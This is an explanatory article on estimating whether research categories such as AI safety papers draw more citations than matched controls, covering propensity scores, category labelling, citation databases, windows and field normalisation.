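# Comparing the influence of research categories with citations and matched controls, and its use on AI safety and capability research

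## What a matched citation comparison measures

A matched citation comparison estimates whether papers on one subject influence later research more than similar papers on other subjects do. Researchers first define a category, the set of papers whose influence they want to measure, such as AI safety papers. They count each paper's forward citations, which are the citations it receives from later works. They then search outside the category for matched controls, which are papers that resemble the category papers in measured traits such as publication date or the authors' earlier citations. These traits are called covariates. The matched difference is the average gap in citations between the category papers and their controls.

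The raw difference in average citations between papers inside and outside a category combines any effect of the subject with the effects of other factors, such as the papers' age and their authors' standing. This is true, for example, when AI safety papers are compared with the rest of AI research.

### Why the raw average misleads

Suppose a category holds 100 papers and the pool outside it holds 1,000. Suppose also that a paper's citations depend only on its age and whether its authors were already well known when it came out, not on its subject.

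| Kind of paper | Citations per paper | Number in the category | Number outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, well-known authors | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Older, little-known authors | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Newer, well-known authors | 30 | 10 | 200 |
| Newer, little-known authors | 10 | 10 | 600 |

The category averages 72 citations per paper and the pool outside it averages 26, a difference of 46. The subject accounts for none of that difference. When each category paper is matched with a control from its own row of the table, the hundred controls also average 72, so the matched difference is zero.

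Age and reputation are confounders in this example because each affects both whether a paper is in the category and how many citations it collects. A trait can be a confounder whether or not anyone measured it, and researchers ought to match on it. The traits they did match on are called covariates. Most arguments about a finished study concern confounders that were not among its covariates.

Controls are easy to find when papers are matched on two yes-or-no traits, which give four kinds of paper, but twenty traits give over a million kinds, most of which contain no papers. Statisticians had worked on choosing good matches since the 1970s, according to *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010), and matching on many traits was a persistent difficulty. *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) proved that matching on a single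 number, the probability that a unit with given covariates receives the treatment, is enough to remove the bias due to all the observed covariates. In a citation study, this propensity score is the estimated probability that a paper with given covariates belongs to the category. The paper's example compared 590 heart patients who had bypass surgery with 925 who had drugs, using 74 covariates. Within each of five groups sorted by propensity score, the surgical and drug patients were more alike on these covariates than random assignment would be expected to make them. *Causal Effects in Non-Experimental Studies* later tested propensity scores on a job-training programme and reported that they succeeded in estimating its effect.

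Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, took up the method later. *The generalized propensity score methodology for estimating unbiased journal impact factors* (Mutz and Daniel, 2012) applied it to 2,138 papers in nine microscopy journals, to separate a journal's effect on citations from the effect of the kind of papers it prints. *Matched Control Groups for Modeling Events in Citation Data* (Farys and Wolbring, 2017) re-examined a claim that a Nobel Prize had raised citations to the laureate and set off a chain reaction in the surrounding citation network. The claim was based on comparing citations before and after the prize. The 2017 paper added a tailor-made control group and found neither effect.

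The application closest to a comparison of subjects is *Should citations be field-normalized in evaluative bibliometrics?* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2019). It covers 308,231 articles published from 2000 to 2005 in ten Web of Science subject categories, and counts their citations up to the end of 2017. It weights papers instead of pairing them, giving more weight to a paper whose traits are unusual in its own field. Weighting lowered the average for immunology papers from 42.2 citations to 31.7 and raised the average for artificial intelligence papers from 23.2 to 40.7.

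So adjustment can reverse an order as well as narrow a gap. The adjusted order is not very reliable either. The covariates did not include publication year, although the oldest papers had about five more years to collect citations than the newest. The artificial intelligence papers also had a raw mean of 23 citations with a standard deviation of 180, which suggests that a small number of papers account for much of the average.

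### Three questions that one study can blur

"Are papers in this category more influential?" can mean at least three things, and the answers need not agree.

A matched comparison can be used to find out whether a typical category paper, picked at random, would probably have more citations than its control. This can be measured by the median, or by the share of pairs in which the category paper has more citations. The average is unsuitable because citations are distributed so unevenly. Across the whole sample of Bornmann and colleagues, the mean was 30 citations and the median 13. In an extreme case, nine of ten category papers might collect 5 citations each and the tenth 500, while each of their ten controls collects 20. The typical category paper would then have a quarter as many citations as its control, even though the category's average would be 54.5, against 20 for the controls.

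The question can also be about the category's total influence, in which case the number of papers matters as much as the citations each one gets. A category of 200 papers with 40 citations each receives 8,000 citations, while a category of 5,000 papers with 10 each receives 50,000, so later research draws more on the second category overall. Multiplying the matched difference by the number of papers in the category gives a useful but different quantity, the surplus of citations over what an equal number of comparable papers would have received.

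The question can also be whether being in the category causes a paper to receive citations it would not otherwise have had. People tend to assume this reading because "matched", "control" and "treatment" are all terms from experiments. It is by far the hardest of the three readings to defend.

### Can a subject be a treatment?

The causal question compares the citations a paper would receive if it belonged to the category with the citations the same paper would receive if it did not. Only one of these outcomes can occur, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the fundamental problem of causal inference. A randomised experiment avoids this problem on average, because random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups alike in other respects, apart from chance differences. Matching tries to approximate this with non-randomised data.

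A heart patient who had surgery might have had drugs instead, so her missing result is easy to picture. It is harder to picture how many citations a paper on detecting deception in language models would have had if it had been about training them faster, with everything else the same. Changing the subject would also change the title, the argument, the experiments and most of the likely readers, so little would stay the same.

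Holland objected to this kind of claim. He argued that a cause must be something that could in principle be a treatment in an experiment, and that an attribute fails this test because a unit whose attribute changes is no longer the same unit.

A paper with a different subject is a different paper. On this view, the claim that a subject causes citations only reports an association between the two. Greiner, in *Causation and Manipulation*, recalls Holland and Rubin's motto for this view, "no causation without manipulation".

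A paper's journal is much easier to regard as a treatment than its subject, because the same manuscript could be published in one journal or another. Bornmann and colleagues describe a study by Larivière and Gingras of papers published in two different journals, in which the copy in the higher-impact journal received on average twice as many citations as the other copy. The same comparison can't be made for subjects, because changing a paper's subject would make it a different paper.

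The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a standard complaint about theories like Holland's, that they tie causation too closely to what human beings can practically manipulate. This complaint doesn't make it easier to treat a paper's subject as a cause, because Holland asked only for a treatment that is possible in principle. The difficulty is more that nobody can say what a paper would be with a different subject than that nobody has the power to change its subject.

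Bornmann and colleagues offer a partial answer. They argue that interdisciplinary work blurs the borders between fields, so papers with the same covariates might be interchangeable between them. This seems plausible for papers near a border. For example, a paper on making image classifiers robust to small changes in their input might be placed in a safety category or outside it with almost no change to its text. The argument is much less plausible for papers in the middle of a category, which are often the ones people have in mind.

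Another solution is to make the research team the unit. A team can choose between two projects, and a funder could in principle assign the projects by lot. The causal question then becomes whether the same team, starting at the same date, would have drawn more citations by working on one subject than on the other. Holland's rule allows this question, which also determines which covariates are admissible. Rosenbaum and Rubin require covariates measured before the treatment, such as the team's earlier citations and the starting date. The paper's length, reference list and journal don't qualify because the team settles them after choosing the subject, and matching on them may remove part of the effect under study.

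Bornmann and colleagues adjusted for all three. They were asking whether a field is more than the sum of its attributes, and the adjustment suits that question better than it suits a funder's.

Funders want these estimates because they must choose between lines of research before the results are in. Colugnati and colleagues, for instance, used propensity scores in 2014 to evaluate BIOTA, a Brazilian programme of biodiversity research. Forecasters want them to predict how quickly a given kind of work will feed into later work. A forecaster can use a stable association without knowing its cause, but a funder who acts on one is assuming that it will hold for the papers that the funding produces. Klebel and Traag, in *Introduction to causality in science studies*, warn that policy recommendations can be useless or even harmful when they mistake predictive effects for causal ones.

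### The steps of a study

The middle steps below follow the procedure of Bornmann and colleagues, adapted to a single category with matched controls.

1. Define the category by a written rule, and fix the rule before looking at any citations.
2. Choose a citation window, the fixed time after publication during which citations count, and collect the forward citations of every paper inside and outside the category. If the papers come from several fields, decide whether to apply field normalisation, which means dividing or ranking a paper's citations against papers of the same field, year and type.
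3. Record the raw gap, so that readers can later see what the matching changed.
4. Choose the covariates and compare the category with the outside pool on each of them.
5. Estimate the propensity scores and check overlap: papers with similar scores have to exist both inside and outside the category. A category paper with no counterpart outside has no usable control.
6. Select the matched controls and check balance, meaning how alike the two groups now are on the covariates. If they still differ, revise the matching and check again, without consulting the citation results.
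7. Compute the matched difference and its margin of error, and report the medians and the totals separately.
8. Ask how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to produce the result, and run a leave-one-out test, which recomputes the result with one paper removed to see how far it depends on that paper.

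## Deciding which papers belong to the category

The rule that defines a category can use keywords, experts' lists of papers, the authors' employers or funders, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a language model that reads titles and abstracts. Two sensible rules for the same subject can select almost entirely different papers, so the choice of rule may affect the result more than the matching does.

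Precision is the share of the selected papers that belong to the category. Recall is the share of the papers in the category that the rule selects. To estimate either, someone has to decide which papers belong, and usually human raters do this by reading a sample. A careful study therefore reports how much its raters agree. One common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

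### Keywords

A keyword rule uses only the words in a paper's title and abstract, so it is easy to apply and anyone can repeat it. Researchers check it by reading a sample of the papers it selects and testing whether it finds papers they already know to be relevant. The rule selects irrelevant papers when other fields use the same words, and it misses relevant papers that use different terms.

Gain-of-function research has both problems. Biologists use the term for any genetic change that gives an organism a new function, while US policymakers use it mostly for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. In May 2025 an executive order prohibited federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. It relied on seven criteria from a 2012 policy, such as whether the research makes an agent more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment.

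Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, searched PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, and found 20,099 papers with "gain of function" in the title or abstract. About 73% of these concerned mutations in genes, mostly human ones, and mentioned no microbe. After filtering the rest by computer and reading titles and abstracts by hand, they had 145 papers that looked dangerous. Of these, 59 were reviews, commentaries or policy papers and 47 were experiments on drug resistance. Only 15 of the remaining 39 met the federal criteria, so the keyword's precision in finding dangerous research is below 0.1%.

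The keyword search also has poor recall. Godbold and colleagues also collected 62 papers in which researchers moved a genetic sequence into a different species of microbe and gave that microbe a function involved in causing disease. Only 12 had the term "gain of function" in the title or abstract. Some of the 62 wouldn't meet the federal criteria, because the sequence only helped the microbe stick to host cells, so 12 in 62 is only a rough estimate of recall. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a commentary by a long-standing collaborator of several of the paper's authors, concludes that a keyword screen would miss most of the research that oversight is meant to catch.

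A search for "alignment" among AI papers would presumably run into similar trouble, since researchers also use the word for matching images to captions.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples and can pick up combinations of words that a short keyword list would miss. Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, built one at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They used PubMed's index terms to narrow the literature to 159,227 candidate papers. That was too many to label by hand, so they wrote 201 rough rules. For example, "recombinant" counted in favour of including a paper, and "human trial" counted against it. The team combined the rules to give the papers provisional labels, then trained a neural network on those labels. This process identified about 7,000 papers on gain or loss of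 function, published between 2000 and mid-2022.

The team then had subject experts read samples of the papers. They estimated recall at 0.80 from 200 documents and precision at 0.58 from another 1,000, so about four in ten of the papers that the classifier selected did not belong. The raters mostly agreed with one another, with an alpha of 0.85 on the 50 documents that all of them read. If the 7,000 is the classifier's raw output, about 4,100 of those papers belong to the category, and the recall estimate implies that about 5,100 of the candidates do.

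Different definitions, rather than classifier errors, explain the gap between 7,000 papers and 15. Schuerger and colleagues counted any experiment that changed a pathogen's ability to cause disease in either direction, including those that weaken strains to make vaccines. Godbold's team counted only dangerous experiments, and only in papers that used the term "gain-of-function". Someone asking whether "gain-of-function research" is influential could defend either definition, but each would measure the influence of a different set of papers.

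Agreement between raters also depends on how much judgement the definition requires. Godbold and colleagues asked three specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience, whether 22 papers on viruses met the federal criteria. All three said yes to nine and no to six, and they split on seven. Alpha for those votes comes to about 0.57. The second and third specialists saw the first one's verdicts before giving their own, so alpha might have been lower if they had worked independently. But the team had chosen these papers to illustrate how hard the judgement is, and a random sample might have been easier. One study, on a gene from the Orf virus, also seems to appear twice in the published list of votes, with a vote of three to nil in one row and two to one in the other.

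Disagreement this large limits validation, because checking a classifier against labels can't show that it is more accurate than those labels. The same limit applies to AI safety, where the Emerging Technology Observatory uses a trained classifier to find papers.

### How random errors shrink the gap

Labelling errors would do fairly predictable damage if they had nothing to do with citations. Suppose that comparable papers outside the category average *m* citations and papers truly inside it average *m* + *d*, so the true gap is *d*. If a share *p* of the labelled group truly belongs, that group averages *m* + *pd*. If a share *q* of the controls also truly belongs, because the rule missed those papers, the controls average *m* + *qd*. The observed gap is therefore

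(*m* + *pd*) − (*m* + *qd*) = (*p* − *q*)*d*.

If the label's precision *p* is 0.8, *q* is 0.05 and the true gap is 10 citations, the measured gap would be 7.5. With CSET's precision of 0.58 and the same *q*, it would be 5.3.

The same factor applies to the share of pairs in which the category paper has more citations, measured as its difference from 50%, if errors for the two papers in a pair are independent. If category papers truly have more citations in 60% of pairs, a study with *p* − *q* = 0.75 would measure 57.5%. There is no such simple rule for medians.

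When the category is a small part of a large pool, *q* is close to zero in the pool. It can be much higher among matched controls, because the outside papers that most resemble category papers include the ones that the rule missed. For example, if half the papers in a subfield of 1,000 belong to the category, a classifier with precision and recall of 0.8 labels 500 papers, 400 of them correctly, and misses 100 that belong. If the controls come from the 500 unlabeled papers, *q* is 0.2 and a true gap of 10 is measured as 6. It is therefore worth having raters read a sample of the chosen controls as well as a sample of the pool.

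Researchers who know *p* and *q* can divide the observed gap by *p* − *q*, which turns 7.5 back into 10. The margin of error grows by the same factor, so 7.5 ± 6 becomes 10 ± 8 and the result is no more certain than before. The two shares are also estimates. If raters check 50 labelled papers and find 40 correct, the true precision could plausibly be from 0.67 to 0.89.

### Expert lists and affiliations

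An expert list contains the papers that experts name or that review articles cite. An affiliation rule selects papers from chosen organisations or funders. Researchers can check an expert list by asking a second group of experts to make their own and comparing the two, although this will not reveal papers that both groups forgot. To check an affiliation rule, they need to read papers from inside and outside the chosen organisations, because those organisations can also publish on other subjects and people elsewhere may publish on this one.

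In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel (2020) combined the two approaches. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They asked safety organisations for their papers, took further references from review articles, and judged each paper by written criteria. A paper had to be motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI safe and contribute substantively to it. They excluded papers that would probably have been written without that concern. They aimed for near-complete coverage only of conventional research from 17 organisations since 2016, about 360 items. The database also held about 570 other items, with less complete coverage.

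*RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) tested whether crowd workers and language models could reproduce these labels. The models received written instructions and up to 50 labelled examples. The score was F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, averaged over the "safety" and "not safety" labels. Crowd workers scored 0.609 and the language model GPT-3 scored 0.656. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 0.344. Crowd workers averaged 0.735 across the benchmark's 11 tasks, so they found this one harder than most.

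Language models have become much better since then. By the following year, *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) had already reported a method that outscored the crowd workers, averaging 75.8% over the 11 tasks against their 73.5%. The crowd workers' score is probably the more lasting result, because it suggests that non-specialists could not reproduce the compilers' decisions from written criteria alone. Even a perfect score would have shown only agreement with the compilers, and Riedel said that neither of them had technical expertise in the field.

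Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, objected that the database was biased towards large organisations such as DeepMind. It included AugMix, a 2019 paper on making image classifiers more robust, but left out another 2019 paper by the same first author, Dan Hendrycks, on image corruptions. The omitted paper had four times as many citations and would have topped the database's list for that year by a wide margin. The main difference Steinhardt could see was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind.

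Riedel replied that the bias was towards safety organisations, not large ones. The compilers could ask an organisation for its papers, but they had no easy way to track researchers who belonged to none. He added the missing papers for the time being, though he thought Hendrycks's work was borderline. He expected a later review to drop the additions, because people would have written them even without any concern about transformative AI. Steinhardt answered that about half of the DeepMind papers would then have to be dropped too, since they covered nearly identical topics. He also worried that judging papers by their motivation leads compilers to rely on an organisation's brand. Riedel agreed that it could, and said he would drop most of those DeepMind papers as well.

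Steinhardt seems to have been right about the inconsistency. Riedel's remedy would make the rule more consistent but the category narrower, which is reasonable for a side project with two compilers. Steinhardt preferred to widen the category, and suggested including early papers that had opened up productive lines of safety work. That could suit a database for donors and researchers, but it would invalidate a citation study, because papers would be included because later work drew on them, making the category influential by definition.

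### Why errors related to fame are worse

The database left out the more-cited paper. Errors like this violate the assumption behind the (*p* − *q*) formula, and a few of them can reverse a result.

Suppose a category has 100 papers. Ninety have 10 citations each and ten have 200 each, so the average is 29. Comparable papers outside the category average 20, so the true gap is 9. Now suppose the labelling rule misses five of the ten highly cited papers and makes no other mistake. The remaining 95 papers average 20 and the measured gap disappears, even though precision is perfect and recall is 95%. If the five missed papers also replace five controls that have 20 citations each, the control average rises to about 29.5. The category then seems to trail by about 9.5 citations, whereas the formula would have given a lead of about 8.5.

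Errors in the other direction can create a gap where none exists. Suppose papers inside and outside the category both average 20 citations, but a fifth of the labelled group is famous papers from outside it, averaging 70. The labelled group then averages 30, a lead of 10. Correcting for random errors, with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.05, would raise this false lead to 13.3.

There is some reason to expect such errors in practice. Riedel and Deibel warned that papers on the borderline of their subject, such as those closer to autonomous vehicles, have wider audiences and can dominate the citation counts, so the papers with the least certain labels can affect the average most. Experts are also more likely to remember well-known papers when they draw up a list, and a language model may recognise a famous paper and repeat the label others have given it.

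A random check of 50 papers will probably miss the few that most affect the result, so a study needs to check the most cited papers in both groups separately. The raters should not see citation counts or authors' names. If they still disagree about a famous paper, the study can report the result once with that paper inside the category and once with it outside.

### Labels that follow the team

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing* that people tend to treat research as safety research by default when it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. They call this "safety by association". In their view, some of this work would pass for an ordinary capabilities paper with different framing and authors. They also suspect that some researchers describe their work in terms of safety because grantmakers want to fund safety. The paper does not try to count how often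 either happens.

They did measure whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers report progress, track anything apart from general ability. They standardised the scores of 26 chat models on capability benchmarks covering areas such as mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, then extracted the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. This component accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models, and they used each model's position on it as its capabilities score. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and the models' results on each safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher result means a safer model.

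| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on overseeing advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
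| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, so the top four safety benchmarks are about as hard to tell apart from capability benchmarks as capability benchmarks are from each other. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly measure general capabilities and training compute. They want the field to define safety research by goals that can be empirically separated from general capabilities, and to stop relying on verbal arguments about what should help.

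Their test does not depend on where a paper's authors work, which is a clear advantage when drawing a category boundary. But it sorts benchmarks, while a citation study has to sort papers, and many papers introduce no benchmark and report no score on one. The answer can also depend on the metric within a single topic. For calibration, which concerns whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one common metric had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on a test of general knowledge and another had 20.1%.

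Benchmark correlations are also hard to apply to individual papers. A correlation across models of very different sizes shows that larger models score better, but not what a particular paper's method does to a model of fixed size. A method could improve truthfulness in a given model without making that model more capable. Ren and colleagues recognise that researchers can hold the model constant, but they think this norm is too weak to prevent misuse of a popular benchmark. They may well be right about the incentives that benchmarks create, but comparing results on a fixed model seems more relevant to classifying a single paper.

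### Language models that read titles and abstracts

The AI Safety Research Tracker is a public dataset that uses a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify papers from three leading machine learning conferences. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The model used each paper's title and abstract to put it into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness together with reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It placed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class. It then assigned each of these to one of 17 subdomains and scored how centrally the paper addresses safety.

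| Year | Share labelled safety | Papers labelled safety | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The tracker's makers also searched the papers' full text for links to safety organisations and funders, which shows how many papers an affiliation rule would have missed. Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers they could retrieve, about 600 had a verified link. The share fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. The makers regard these as minimum figures and estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations. Even so, an affiliation rule that found about half of the safety papers in 2019 would find only about a sixth of them now. The results also depend on how the rule treats co-authors.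 Google DeepMind has 107 of the papers if any co-author counts and 42 if it must have led the work.

The makers have published their instructions to the model and its reasoning for every paper, so outsiders can dispute individual labels. But they give no estimate of precision or recall with the counts, and for a category this rare, even a low rate of false positives matters. If the model wrongly labelled 1% of the papers that are not about safety, about 540 entries would be false and precision would fall to roughly 77%. The rate can't have been that high in 2019, when the model labelled only 0.3% of papers as safety. It may have risen since, because more papers outside the category now study the same language models as the papers inside it.

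The makers call the boundary between safety and truthfulness, explainability and fairness inherently fuzzy. They also note that conference acceptances leave out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears. The labels don't measure how relevant a paper is to catastrophic risk. The makers found that language models judge this badly and that human judgements can conflict.

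Ren and colleagues suspect that some authors describe capabilities research as safety research to please funders. If so, a model that reads only the title and abstract, where authors frame their work, will tend to label these papers as safety research. Raters could test for this by labelling a sample of papers from the methods and results alone and comparing their labels with the model's.

In a citation study that uses these labels, the average for "safety" would mostly reflect a few large subdomains. Of the 2,328 papers, 657 are on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and 457 are on alignment training, while nine are on AI control, which tries to keep models safe even if they are misaligned. Ren and colleagues' benchmark test could not settle which interpretability papers belong, because they left out transparency research, which had no well-established benchmarks.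 A more practical check is to repeat the comparison with only the papers that the tracker scores as most central and see whether the gap remains.

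## Counting forward citations

A database counts a forward citation to a paper when it matches an entry in a later work's reference list to its record of the paper. Databases cover different reference lists and sometimes match an entry to the wrong record, so the same paper has a different count in each. Researchers also make choices, such as how many years to count and whether to include authors' citations of their own work. Any of these choices can change the matched difference if it affects category papers and controls unequally.

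### Databases

Web of Science is a commercial database that grew out of the Science Citation Index, which covered 613 journals when it began in 1963. Google Scholar searches the web for the full texts of articles, books, reports and theses, so it covers much more but has less control over the quality of its sources. OpenAlex, launched in 2022, is a database that anyone can download for free. Semantic Scholar is a free academic search engine that programs can also query. Much AI research appears in conference proceedings and preprints, so a database built around journals will probably miss many citations to that research.

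Google Scholar's citation counts are hard to reproduce. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) notes that Google Scholar has no official interface for automated queries. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, reports that Google Scholar's counts change over time and between queries.

OpenAlex is easier to check, but its records have gaps. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, report that for 16.8 million recent publications it held 586 million references, while Web of Science held 725 million and Scopus, another commercial database, held 727 million. These totals average about 35 references per paper in OpenAlex and 43 in the other two. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024), the source of these figures, still concludes that OpenAlex's coverage is comparable to that of the other two. One likely reason is that OpenAlex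 drops references to works it doesn't index, and those references could not have added to an indexed paper's count.

Databases can also contain citations that the citing paper does not include. OpenAlex takes many of its references from Crossref, where publishers deposit them without any check. Borrego and Urbano describe an investigation of three journals from one publisher, in which at least 9% of the references examined did not appear in the articles.

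Semantic Scholar's main weakness seems to be in recording where a paper appeared. Ratul, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MasterSet*, searched it for every paper from four large AI conferences and compared the results with the official proceedings. The results included 19,822 records that did not belong and left out 21,053 papers that did, some of them because Semantic Scholar had not yet indexed the latest conferences. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* instead took 60,406 titles from seven conferences' proceedings and looked them up in Semantic Scholar, which had 99.3% of them. So a study should take its list of papers from the proceedings and use the database only for the citations. The same applies to OpenAlex. *Quantifying gendered citation imbalance in computer science conferences* (2024) found that conference names in OpenAlex were often missing or ambiguous, and took them from DBLP, a computer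 science bibliography, instead.

### Preprints and self-citations

Many AI papers exist as both a preprint and a conference paper, and later authors may cite either. According to *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), about 80% of the papers that Semantic Scholar lists for NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML from 2022 to 2024 have a version on arXiv, the main preprint server. If the database keeps two records for a paper, a study that uses only one of them will undercount the paper's citations.

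Adding the citation counts of a preprint and its published version double-counts works that appear on both lists. If the preprint's record has 30 citing works, the published version's record has 20, and five works are on both lists, the merged count is 45 rather than 50. The citing works may also exist in two versions that need merging.

Choosing the record with the larger count can also be wrong. Borrego and Urbano found two OpenAlex records for one *Nature* article, one with 66,550 citations and the other with 3,729. The journal's website showed 3,473, so the smaller count was almost certainly more accurate.

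Self-citations are citations from works that share at least one author with the cited paper. Excluding them makes sense if the question is whether other people took up the work. A study of how research feeds into later research has some reason to keep them, since a team that builds on its own results is also influenced by those results. Self-citations can bias a comparison when the two groups differ in team size, because a paper with twelve authors has more people who may later cite it than a paper with two. Reporting the matched difference with and without self-citations takes little extra work.

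### Citation windows

Suppose one paper came out on 1 January 2021 and another on 1 January 2024, and a researcher counts the citations of both at the end of 2025.

| Citations received in | 2021 paper | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 4 | 6 |
| Second year | 12 | 18 |
| Third year | 15 | – |
| Fourth year | 12 | – |
| Fifth year | 9 | – |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 52 | 24 |

The older paper has 52 citations and the newer one has 24, but the older paper has had five years to collect them and the newer one has had two. In the first two years after publication, the newer paper received 24 citations and the older one 16, a lead of 50%. Dividing each total by the paper's age understates this lead, because the rate at which a paper is cited rises and falls as it gets older. This method gives 10.4 citations a year for the older paper and 12 for the newer one, a lead of 15%.

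A two-year window excludes 36 of the older paper's 52 citations. A five-year window would include them, but nobody could apply it to the 2024 paper until 2029. This delay is a serious drawback in a field as young as AI safety. As of October 2026, at least 95% of the papers that the AI Safety Research Tracker labels as safety are too recent for a five-year window, and about three quarters are too recent even for a two-year one.

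Short windows can also put groups in the wrong order. *Tracing Long-Term Outcomes of Basic Research Using Citation Networks* (Onken, Miklos and Aragon, 2020) followed papers from 1980 to 1984 that acknowledged support from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), a US agency that funds basic biomedical research. Citations from other papers peaked an average of 4.65 years after publication. Patents at first cited the NIGMS papers less often than they cited later papers further down the citation chain, but over 20 years the NIGMS papers overtook some of those later papers. AI research probably moves faster, but a category with more basic research than its controls could still look weak after two years and strong after ten.

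The citation window should open when a paper first became public. If one paper's preprint came out eleven months before its conference and another's came out the same week as its conference, starting both windows at the conference date treats them unequally. The first paper gets an eleven-month head start if earlier citations are included, and loses the citations it received in those months if they are excluded.

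Equal windows don't correct for the growth of the field between 2021 and 2024. The tracker's three conferences accepted over two and a half times as many papers in 2025 as in 2021, so far more papers could have cited the newer paper in its first two years. That growth alone may explain why it has 24 citations and the older paper has 16.

### Field normalisation and percentiles

The usual field-normalised score is

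*s* = *c* / *e*,

where *c* is the paper's citations and *e* is the average over the same window for its comparison set, the papers of the same field, year and type. If papers like the 2024 one average 16 citations in their first two years, its score is 24 / 16 = 1.5, or 50% above average. If papers like the 2021 one averaged 8, its score is 16 / 8 = 2. The older paper did better against its contemporaries, even though it had fewer citations over an equal window.

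A percentile rank uses the paper's position in the set instead of the average. With *N* papers in the set, *L* of them with fewer citations and *E* with exactly as many (including the paper itself),

*P* = 100 × (*L* + *E*/2) / *N*.

Suppose the 2024 paper is in a set of 200, where 164 papers have fewer than 24 citations and four have exactly 24. Its percentile rank is 100 × (164 + 2) / 200 = 83. If a paper already near the top gained 3,200 more citations, the set's average would double to 32 and the 2024 paper's score would fall to 0.75, but its percentile would stay at 83. However, the percentile hardly distinguishes a paper with 500 citations from one with 50,000.

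Both measures depend on the database classifying papers correctly. OpenAlex treats a wider range of material as articles than Web of Science does (*Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies*, 2025). Borrego and Urbano searched OpenAlex for titles containing "new editor in chief", most of which ought to be editorials, and found that it classed 74% of the 1,751 results as articles. Adding 50 uncited editorials to the set of 200 papers would lower the average from 16 to 12.8 and raise the 2024 paper's score from 1.5 to almost 1.9. Borrego and Urbano also describe a comparison of normalised scores from OpenAlex and three commercial databases for about 335,000 German articles. The scores generally agreed for individual articles but differed significantly when broken down by university and subject area. Comparisons of research categories also use group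 averages, so the agreement on individual articles offers little reassurance.

The choice of field can remove the difference a study is trying to measure. Suppose category papers average 30 citations and all other AI papers average 15. If each paper's citations are divided by the average for AI as a whole, where the category is a tiny part, category papers score about 2 and the others about 1. Now suppose the database has a narrow topic for the subject, and 80 of its 100 papers belong to the category. The topic's average is 27, so those 80 papers score only 1.1, while papers in other topics, with an average of 15, still score 1. The category's lead has fallen from about 100% to 11%, and it would vanish if every paper in the topic belonged to the category. Matching controls on a narrow topic can have the same effect, because nearly all the usable controls would then be closely related to category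 papers.

Normalising against a very broad field can mislead because citation habits vary within AI. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, compared 106,622 papers from 13 conferences in five subfields and found that computer vision had the greatest academic impact. A category with many computer vision papers would therefore look influential when measured against AI as a whole. The best comparison field is probably one that existed before the category and contains plenty of papers outside it. If the category papers and controls come from the same conferences and years, normalisation may add little.

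### Where the citations come from

A citation total doesn't show who is using the research. Citations by destination are the same citations sorted by whether they come from papers inside the category, papers outside it, or patents. Suppose a category paper and its control have these counts.

| Citations from | Category paper | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the category | 25 | 2 |
| Papers in the control's own specialty | 2 | 15 |
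| All other papers | 12 | 12 |
| Patents | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 30 |

The category paper has ten more citations in total than the control. If the study counts only citations from outside the category, the category paper has 14 and the control has 27, but this comparison is unfair to the category paper because the control keeps the citations from its own specialty. If the study excludes citations from both papers' specialties, each has 12. So a growing category can gain a lead in total citations by citing itself, and a study that removes those citations needs to remove their equivalent from the controls. It also has to classify every citing paper, which repeats all the labelling problems on a much larger scale. For AI, the most interesting citations are those of safety papers by capability research.

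### Indirect citations

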